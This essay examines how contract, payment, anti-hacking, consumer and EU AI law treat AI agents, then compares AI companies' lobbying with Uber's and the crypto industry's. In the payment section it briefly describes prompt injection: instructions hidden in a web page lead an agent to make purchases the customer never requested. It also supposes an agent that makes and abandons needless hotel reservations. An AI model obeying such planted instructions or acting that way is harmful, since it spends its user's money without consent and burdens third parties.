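| Tool | She bought the ticket herself | She asked for Costa Rica, and tools don't usually choose between cities |
| Representative | The ticket binds her if the software had authority to buy it, or appeared to | Software can't owe her duties or compensate her for breaking them |
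| Broker | The company running the agent owes her duties of its own, as a travel agency does | The company may have no dealings with the airline and may never handle the money |
| Employee | The employer answers for mistakes made at work | She sets the task, but the company controls how the software does it, so either could be the employer |

### Who is bound by the mistaken booking

American contract law mostly treats AI agents as tools. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew of the terms. Under the official comments, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The comments leave it to the courts to adapt if programs become able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically".

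Under this approach, the woman has bought a ticket to California. She could escape the contract if the airline knew, or should have known, that she was making a mistake, but the sale of an ordinary ticket at the ordinary price gives the airline no reason to suspect one. The model law also lets people undo certain errors when they deal with a company's automated system, but that rule covers errors by "an individual", and the woman typed the right city.

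When both sides of a deal use software, courts have to decide whose knowledge counts. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore crypto exchange Quoine led a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and the firm sued. Singapore's highest court ruled for the firm by four to one in 2020. The majority asked what the programmer had known when writing the program, and found no intent to exploit anyone's mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked what any honest trader would have realised on seeing the price. The majority's question is hard to apply to an agent that uses a language model to book flights, because nobody wrote a rule for choosing them.

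A company cannot easily avoid responsibility for its own software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Responsibility was easier to assign in that case because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website. It would be harder to assign if a customer's agent, running on another company's model, made the error.

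### Whether she authorised the payment

American law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50 and sets less generous limits for debit cards. These limits apply only if the person who used the card lacked authority. The official commentary on the debit-card rules gives the example of a cardholder who lends a card to a relative who then spends too much. The cardholder must pay the whole amount unless they had already told the bank that the relative no longer had authority.

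The woman did not lend her card to a relative, and software is not a "person", but she probably authorised the payment anyway. She made it herself if the software is a tool, and she had supplied the card if the software's provider made it. This result is reasonable from the bank's point of view, since the bank could not have known which city she wanted.

The rules fit even less well when an outsider takes control of the agent. A criminal can hide instructions in a web page that cause an agent reading it to buy something the customer didn't ask for. A thief who steals a card plainly lacks authority, but this criminal never holds the card, and the payment comes from software the customer allowed to pay. The customer has a good argument that nobody authorised the purchase, but the bank can reply that the customer chose to let the agent use the card.

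European payment law puts more weight on approval at the time of purchase. For most online payments, the customer must confirm through two independent checks, and the confirmation must be linked to the exact amount and payee. These rules would block many fraudulent purchases, but they would not have stopped the ticket purchase, because the amount and the airline were correct.

Payment companies are trying to record more of what the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has customers digitally sign a "mandate", which can cover one specific basket or set limits for an agent's later purchases. A signed mandate for a flight to Costa Rica would be strong evidence against whoever supplied the faulty agent, but it would not by itself oblige the airline to refund the ticket.

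### Amazon, Perplexity and permission to enter a website

The agent also had to use the airline's website. The woman can share her account, but the airline owns the servers and may not want software to shop on its site. The leading case on this conflict concerns Amazon, and the U.S. airlines' trade association was among the groups that filed briefs in it.

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does, but includes an Assistant that can shop. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Browsers usually identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity did not use this string to show that an AI agent was active, which made the Assistant harder for Amazon to block.

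Amazon had objected before Comet's release. In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. Amazon had a useful precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit held the start-up Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold.

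Judge Smith (2026) cancelled it on 4 August, writing for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the panel had to decide who was using the tool to enter Amazon's computers. The user's browser contacted Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did, so it was the user who gained access. The panel thought the 2016 case had assumed access without discussing it. The law is also mainly criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour, and Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

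Amazon had argued that an agent is more than a browser because it acts autonomously, and pointed to Perplexity's own description of the Assistant as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". The panel did not reject the comparison for all purposes. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and whether a company with more control over its agent might itself count as gaining access. The reasoning depends on how the agent is built. An agent that runs in a company's data centre and contacts the shop from there would be much harder to describe as the user's browser, so companies have a reason to copy Comet's design, much as Aereo designed its antennas to suit an earlier ruling.

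Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the August ruling stands.

The ruling did not give agents a right to enter, and Amazon can still set terms for its own customers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Amazon has turned from hacking law to contract. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just blocked Meta's assistant Muse, whose users saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" breached Amazon's Conditions of Use. Perplexity never signed those conditions, which weakens the contract route. Amazon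 has acknowledged that Perplexity never signed, according to Perplexity's appeal brief as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land. Amazon's customers did agree to the conditions, but a shop gains little from suing its customers and can simply block the software.

So the woman's permission probably protects her agent's provider from a hacking claim if the agent works as Comet does. The airline may still forbid agents in its terms and block them.

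An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents, like food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, should respect a business's decision not to take part. This comparison treats the agent's provider as a broker. It suits a company that advertises another firm's goods to the public, but it is less convincing for software that clicks through a shop on behalf of an existing customer. Amazon also sells its own agents and complains that outside ones bypass its personalised pages, so it has commercial reasons to keep them out. Its demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't trace a fault. But identification also makes agents easy to refuse, and a rule that required it without limiting refusals would let large shops decide which agents their customers may use.

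### Consumer law written for human shoppers

Consumer law would have helped the woman more than contract law if she had looked at her ticket sooner. Under American rules, if a flight is at least a week away, the airline must either hold a reservation at the quoted price for 24 hours or allow free cancellation within 24 hours of booking. She didn't notice the problem until three days later. The EU gives people two weeks to withdraw from most online purchases, but not from plane tickets.

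Many consumer rules protect buyers by requiring sellers to show them information. An EU trader must show the main features and total price just before the order, and the order button must make clear that clicking it means paying. Otherwise, the contract doesn't bind the consumer. When an AI agent places the order, the trader can comply fully even though no human sees the screen. Rules against misleading sales tactics have a similar problem, because courts usually ask how a practice would affect an average consumer. Text that only software reads could mislead every agent that visits a page without misleading any human visitor.

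Rules for brokers could close part of this gap. US aviation law defines a "ticket agent" broadly enough to include a person who arranges air travel, and it forbids ticket agents from deceiving customers. It is unsettled whether the definition covers a company whose software books through the customer's own account. The question would matter most if the company took commission from certain airlines, because the customer could not easily tell why the software had picked one flight over another.

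### Who pays when an agent harms a stranger

Suppose the agent also reserves rooms at nine small hotels while comparing them and never cancels the eight it doesn't need. The hotels have no contract with the agent's provider. They may have a claim against the woman under the booking terms, but she didn't know about the reservations.

Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software cannot be careless or intend anything in the legal sense. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI programs by objective standards of behaviour, so that a court can hold the people and companies who use them responsible for unreasonable conduct. Courts would still have to choose between the user and the provider. The tests of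 control used for ride-hailing drivers point mostly to the provider, which decides how the software works and can change it at any time.

Ordinary negligence law needs no new category, but the hotels would have to show what the provider should have done differently, and courts are reluctant to award damages to strangers for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability rules exclude such losses. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability in California by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The court must still divide responsibility among these companies.

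### How the EU AI Act treats agents

The AI Act does not mention agents, but the European Commission argues in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and its disclosure rules therefore apply to agents, as will its rules on high-risk uses once they take effect. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also contribute to its being classified as posing systemic risk, which brings stricter rules. The Commission calls these views preliminary.

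Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that legislators deliberately defined AI systems broadly so that the law would not need rewriting whenever designs changed. When an agent is built on another company's model, the model's provider has one set of duties and the agent's provider has another. The agent provider's duties depend on what the agent does and to whom. An agent that handles refunds mainly has to disclose that it is AI, while one that screens job applicants is high-risk. The flight-booking agent would fall under the lighter rules, which do not require it to book the right flight.

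Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but object that its duties assume a system with clear boundaries when it goes on sale, a fairly stable level of risk, and distinct roles for provider and deployer. What the booking agent can do depends on which accounts its user connects later. One company may have made the model, another the agent and a third the payment tool, and each may lack information that the others hold. Gardhouse and colleagues also think that the Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy, suit a system that produces single outputs better than one that carries out a long task.

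Federico Faroldi goes further and finds the Act's idea of intended purpose structurally unsuited to agents. A chatbot's user chooses what to use it for, but a manager might tell an office agent to "fill the vacancy in accounts" and the agent might decide on its own to rank the applicants. If the vendor had excluded recruitment, it would be even less clear than with a chatbot whether the manager had changed the product's purpose under Article 25, because the manager's instruction never mentioned ranking.

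Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg want regulators to oversee how agents are combined. One agent might find flights, another pay for them and a third file the expenses. Each could pass its own tests, but the later ones could still carry forward a mistake made by the first. The Act regulates systems that have a provider, and it is hard to say who provides a chain that a customer assembled.

Despite these criticisms, the Act can still restrict agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, so a provider could not lawfully sell it once the high-risk rules apply.

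### Four faults in definitions of agentic AI

To create a separate category, legislators would have to define it. Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared eleven laws, guidelines and frameworks with six developers' technical documents and found four recurring faults.

- **Anthropomorphism.** Definitions describe software as if it thought like a person. The UK's data protection regulator refers to agents that "plan, reason, take actions and learn", which Osmond and Jego consider a misleading account of a program that predicts text.
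- **Architectural conflation.** Definitions confuse a powerful model with an agent. A very advanced model that only writes text cannot act on anything, while an older, smaller one that can change a database is an agent.
- **The levels-of-autonomy fallacy.** Definitions treat autonomy as a scale. Osmond and Jego see a change of structure, from producing one answer to running a loop in which the program acts, checks the result and acts again.
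- **The learning-and-memory myth.** Definitions suggest that agents learn and remember as they work. In most products the model itself stays fixed after training, and the surrounding software stores notes and feeds them back to it.

The faults matter because they direct attention to the model, when the risk often comes from the code around it. The booking agent can spend $540 or $54,000 depending on the permissions somebody gave it. A definition limited to the most autonomous systems would also leave out simpler agents that already have such permissions.

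The criticism of scales is less persuasive. An agent that asks before each payment is safer than one that doesn't, even if both run the same loop, and a law could sensibly treat them differently. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition describes a system that works by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", which uses some of the human vocabulary they object to. They also criticize the idea of foreseeable misuse, since a developer can't predict each step an agent will take. But they also say that an agent's instructions and tools set its limits, and a developer can foresee that software with a payment card may buy the wrong thing.

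### Legal identity or a responsible owner

Some proposals would give AI systems a legal status of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 specialists in robotics, AI and law objected in an open letter the following year. The Commission never proposed the status, and in 2020 the Parliament said there was no need for it.

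The idea has returned with AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel and colleagues point out that software can copy itself, split and disappear, so a victim may not know which system did the damage. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run, and which could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. The law has long let companies, which are not human beings either, own things and owe money. If an algorithmic corporation had made the hotel reservations, the hotels could claim against its assets without first proving who was careless.

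An argument against making an AI agent a legal person is that doing so could shield its owner and developer from liability. If the owner funds the agent with only $100, claimants can't recover more than that from it, and the company that built it has a new way to limit its losses. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, but legislators could require the owner to carry insurance without making the agent a legal person. Owners who want to avoid responsibility are also the least likely to register their agents. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

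If the law keeps treating agents as objects, their makers and users cannot shift responsibility to the software. This works less well when nobody can find the owner, as with the Ooki DAO's trading programs, which kept running after a court ordered the website offline. Attaching an identifier to each agent that names the person or company answerable for it would help, without requiring the law to treat software as a person. Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed such identifiers, and Amazon has unilaterally made a similar demand that shopping agents identify themselves.

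A dedicated category could also apply to the companies that run agents, just as California's licence for transportation network companies applies to Uber rather than to the car. It might require spending limits, a record of what the customer asked for, confirmation of important details, and insurance for mistakes. A screen showing the destination before payment would have been enough to prevent the mistaken ticket to San Jose.

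## How companies grow inside a gap and influence the law that follows

Legislatures would have to pass a law to make agent companies carry insurance or show customers a confirmation screen, and the companies would lobby over every clause. Uber, Airbnb and the crypto exchanges went through the same process, and they already had many customers when legislators began to write rules for them, as some of them had planned.

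*Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, by law professors Barry and Pollman (2016), named the practice of entering a line of business whose success depends on changing the law, and setting out to change it. Ordinary lobbying is more defensive. American carmakers have long fought fuel-efficiency rules, for example, but their companies weren't founded to repeal them. The term applies to a line of business rather than a whole company. Google's search engine was plainly legal, while its self-driving cars needed states to allow them on public roads. A regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule also counts as a change in the law, because the company gains as much as it would from a repeal.

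### Launching before anyone says yes

Such a company usually starts without asking permission. It picks a favourable reading of the law and argues that officials could not have meant to forbid a service that did not exist when they wrote the rules. Uber reportedly ignored an early order from San Francisco's regulators to stop, and in Paris it paid its drivers' fines. According to Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, when Lyft began using unlicensed drivers, Uber still worked with registered limousines and lobbied cities to prosecute Lyft. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Once Uber had copied the service, it argued instead that the law was unclear.

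Overlapping regulators can also help companies. Barry and Pollman quote the investor Marc Andreessen passing on a lawyer's advice about bitcoin. The lawyer said that because bitcoin could count as a currency, a commodity and a security, the agencies would fight over who regulated it, and an investor's job was to "sneak through the fight".

The company then tries to become "too big to ban" before regulators act. Uber grew from 60 cities to 250 between 2013 and 2014, and sometimes cut fares so far that it lost money on each ride. Cheap rides brought in customers, who were also voters and would complain if a politician took the service away.

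When officials try to restrict the company, it asks its customers for help. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a predicted 25-minute wait under his plan and linked to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the proposal. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, the chair of the county commission withdrew a bill within days of a similar campaign, and a version that Uber supported won its first vote by ten to two. Airbnb spent $8.4 million that year on defeating a San Francisco ballot measure to restrict short-term rentals, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors for the campaign.

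### Where the tactics work

The business has to add users quickly and cheaply, which a software company can do but an advertising agency can't. It also needs regular contact with them, and knowing where they live helps it direct each complaint to the right councillor. Barry and Pollman also think some users should be wealthy, because American laws change most often when high earners want them to, and some should have stories that win sympathy. Uber's New York advertisements, for example, featured drivers who had struggled to pay their mortgages.

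The kind of law also affects whether this strategy works. A company can budget for fines, but few executives will risk prison. Running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony in some states, and mobile-payment companies have been more cautious as a result. City and state rules are easier to challenge than national ones, since campaigns cost less and a company that loses in one place can try the next. Judges are less influenced by petitions than mayors are. Napster, the music-sharing service, had a large and growing user base and still went bankrupt after losing in federal court, as Aereo did later. Kang argues that the same is true of private lawsuits, since a competitor or an injured customer who sues has no reason to care how popular the company is.

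Fast growth alone is not enough to win favorable rules. The electric-scooter companies Bird and Lime copied Uber, reached 125 cities and provided more than 10 million rides within a year of launching. But their scooters littered the pavements, and they had no large workforce of drivers to speak up for them. When Santa Monica moved to restrict them, they switched off their scooters and told users to rally outside city hall, but the city still regulated them.

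### The most expensive ballot measure in California

Proposition 22, which made app-based drivers contractors with limited benefits, cost its supporters far more than any of these campaigns. Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash each set aside $30 million on 30 August 2019, nearly three weeks before the governor signed AB5, the law they wanted to escape. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)* gives the final totals.

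| Side | Raised | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | $205.4 million | Uber $59.5 million, DoorDash $52.1 million, Lyft $49.0 million, Instacart $31.6 million, Postmates $13.3 million |
| No | $18.9 million | Labour unions |

The companies outspent the unions by almost eleven to one and spent about $21 per yes vote. No earlier measure in the state had cost as much, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California's ballot measure battles*. Two critics, Meredith Whittaker and Veena Dubal, observed that the $200 million was still much less than the long-term cost of paying drivers a living wage. That difference explains why five rivals were willing to share the cost, but not why 9.96 million people voted yes. Some voters were presumably passengers who expected higher fares and longer waits if the measure failed, as the companies had warned.

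### State laws that overrode the cities

Ride-hailing companies had more trouble with cities than with state legislatures, so they asked the states to take over. Colorado passed the first state law on the industry in 2014. By June 2017, 48 states had some form of law on it, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. Some of these laws dealt only with insurance, but most regulated the industry more broadly, often with a clause that cancelled city rules. *Uber State Interference* (2018), by the workers' rights advocacy group NELP, counted 41 states that had taken away some or all of their cities' power to regulate the industry.

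OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation Preemption and Employment Status of Drivers* reports that most state preemption clauses leave airports, traffic and parking to local authorities, and that a few exempt big cities. Illinois cities can set stricter rules than the state but not more lenient ones.

The city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing companies to fingerprint their drivers. Uber and Lyft forced a public vote on the rule in May 2016 and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. They lost by 56 to 44 percent and left the city. Smaller companies that accepted the rule took over much of the business, and surveys found that most residents had little trouble getting around. A year later the Texas legislature replaced the city's rules with its own, which did not require fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft came back. The state could have required fingerprinting and still had a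 uniform rule, which makes sense for drivers who cross city limits all day.

### Crypto's money in Congress

Barry and Pollman expected the approach to work badly in national politics, where even a large sum can have little effect beside the billions that others spend. The crypto industry avoided this problem by concentrating its money on a limited number of congressional races. It spends mainly through Fairshake, a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from the exchange Coinbase, the token issuer Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

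Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto companies, spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. About $40 million of that went toward unseating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Fairshake claimed credit when he lost. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might well have lost anyway, but other members of Congress could see that opposing the industry might bring similar spending against them. The GENIUS Act on stablecoins became law in July 2025.

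The industry spent more in 2026 but achieved less. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups spent $64 million against Brown, who still won Ohio's other Senate seat. Fairshake said that its candidates had won 86 of the 93 races it entered, but most of those wins came in races they were expected to win. By White's count, they won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The CLARITY Act, which would settle who regulates most tokens, had already stalled in the Senate in September.

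There is limited evidence that crypto bought its laws. A group that backs safe candidates will have many friends in Congress whether or not its money changed any election result. Fear of its spending may have mattered more, and White thinks Fairshake's losses have weakened that fear considerably.

### What passengers gained

The strongest argument for regulatory entrepreneurs is that people like what they sell. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Peter Cohen and colleagues (2016) tried to estimate the consumer surplus from UberX, Uber's basic service. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that people would have paid and what they did pay. It is hard to measure because prices usually rise with demand, which makes it difficult to isolate how price affects demand.

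Uber's pricing software made it possible to isolate the effect of price on demand. When drivers were scarce, it calculated a multiplier for the fare and rounded it to one decimal place. A passenger with a multiplier of 1.249 saw 1.2, and one with 1.251 saw 1.3. Their situations were practically identical, so if fewer people booked at 1.3, the price was the reason. The researchers repeated this comparison at each step, using almost 50 million observations, to trace how demand fell as fares rose. They estimated that UberX gave passengers in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco a surplus of $2.9 billion in 2015, about $1.60 for every dollar they spent. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimate was $6.8 billion.

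Uber supplied the data and employed a co-author, though the method is sound. The main limitation is that the estimate measures what passengers would lose if UberX suddenly disappeared. Many would find another way to travel within a few months, so the lasting gain is smaller. The estimate also leaves out taxi drivers' losses and extra traffic.

Some of the old rules also helped taxi owners more than passengers. New York City had about 12,000 taxi medallions in the 1930s and only about 13,000 some 75 years later. A medallion cost more than $1 million in 2013 and less than $200,000 in 2016, and much of the lost value had come from the shortage. Owners had a strong financial reason to defend the limit, and no single passenger lost enough from it to campaign against it. Uber gave passengers a way to object and was willing to pay for the campaign.

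Kang uses this to argue that launching without permission can be democratic. If Uber had waited for approval, regulators would probably have refused it, and the public would never have known what it was missing. By starting anyway, the company let people try the service and forced officials to decide in public what they would otherwise have settled with lobbyists in private. Kang doesn't claim that the companies are public-spirited or that they always win. The scooter companies lost, as did Airbnb in New York after residents saw its effect on housing. Kang counts both as examples of the public making up its mind.

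### People whom no app organises

This works as a test of public opinion only if the people who are harmed can object as easily as the people who benefit, and often they can't. New York's crackdown on Airbnb may have saved a typical renter about $52 a year. A renter losing that little has little reason to attend a hearing and can't easily tell that a listing down the street is the cause. A host may lose thousands of dollars a year from a crackdown, and Airbnb emails them the councillor's address.

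Barry and Pollman also see the danger in Uber's case. A sensible rule may burden many people slightly while protecting a few from serious harm, and a company can rally the larger group against it. They add that public support is weak evidence when the harm falls outside the voters' own city or when customers can't judge the risk. A passenger can see that a ride is cheap and the car is clean, but not whether the driver's insurance would pay after a crash.

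Austin is also a problem for Kang's argument. The public there tried the service and then voted against the companies' terms, and the legislature overrode the result. Kang mentions this only in a footnote.

The other drawback is delay. California settled the insurance cover for waiting drivers only after a fatal crash, and New York's 2010 ban on most short-term apartment rentals had little effect until 2023. By the time legislators act, the company is usually strong enough to bargain. Barry and Pollman report that Uber often pushed for less insurance and lighter background checks than regulators wanted. Its influence plausibly made the rules on those points worse, even where it improved the rules on competition.

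### How AI companies compare

| Condition | Ride-hailing | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The business needs the law to change | Yes, in most cities | Mostly not met: selling a general chatbot is legal |
| It can add users quickly and cheaply | Yes | Met |
| It can reach its users directly | Yes, through the app | Met |
| The public will defend it | Yes, at first | Disputed |
| Penalties are bearable | Yes, mostly fines | Mostly met, though EU fines can be very large |
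| City or state officials decide | Yes | Partly met: states pass laws, but courts decide claims over copyright and injuries |

Chatbots spread faster than ride-hailing did. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after its launch. Regulators have already adjusted to this growth in at least one case. The FDA decided not to pursue chatbots that only give health information, which benefited OpenAI nearly as much as an exemption would have.

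But AI companies did not have to defy a licensing law to open for business. The closest parallel is copyright, since developers copied huge numbers of books and articles to train their models and argued afterwards that the law allowed it. Private plaintiffs bring these cases and federal judges decide them, and the tactic has usually failed in such cases. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are also private claims.

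It is much less certain that the public would defend AI companies. People use chatbots constantly, but they also worry about jobs, and many object to data centres near their homes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes anger about data centres as one reason for Democratic victories in November. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Barry and Pollman noticed a similar weakness in Google's self-driving cars a decade ago. Uber could put its drivers in its advertisements, while Google was selling a car that did without them. AI companies also struggle to find sympathetic workers to speak for them. Their most useful allies may be other businesses, like the European companies that lobbied to delay the EU's high-risk rules.

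### The push to override state AI laws

AI companies object to state laws much as Uber objected to city ones, because they would have to follow dozens of different sets of rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court.

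The ride-hailing laws generally replaced city rules with state rules on matters such as insurance and background checks. The 2025 ban on state AI laws would have put nothing in their place, which helps explain why almost no senator would defend it.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The largest AI campaign network, Leading the Future, follows Fairshake's model, and Andreessen Horowitz is a major donor to both. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is another of Leading the Future's main funders. Its main opponent, Public First, supports candidates who favour regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic. Unlike Uber and its competitors, which had all paid for the same campaign in California, AI companies were funding both sides.

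*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published by the news site The Intercept, tracked AI groups' spending and found that they changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June, but said the money had drawn attention to AI. Leading the Future was more cautious after that, and by 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

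The industry's groups lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Republicans lost heavily everywhere that month, so these losses reflect the party the groups chose more than voters' opinions on AI. Still, the losses will make it harder for the groups to frighten the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

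### When companies ask for regulation

Leading AI companies have also asked for binding rules. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call.

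AI companies are not unusual in asking for binding rules, since Uber helped write Proposition 22. It matters more whether the rules would restrain the company that proposes them. Proposition 22 gave nobody the power to stop Uber from expanding. By contrast, the plan in Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would require companies building the most advanced models to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

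Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture." The term means an industry has shaped regulation to its own benefit, typically by burdening smaller rivals. Testing and paperwork cost a small developer more in proportion to its income, so the charge is plausible for that part of the plan. It is less plausible for the waiting period and the power to block training, which would bind Anthropic and a few equally advanced competitors first. Those companies might welcome a pause that applied to all of them, but a smaller company could use the time to catch up.

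Barry and Pollman borrow the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which had the support of Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and wanted no competition. Amodei's motives could likewise be principled, commercial or both, but legislators would still have to decide whether dangerous training runs are a real enough risk to justify the power to stop them.
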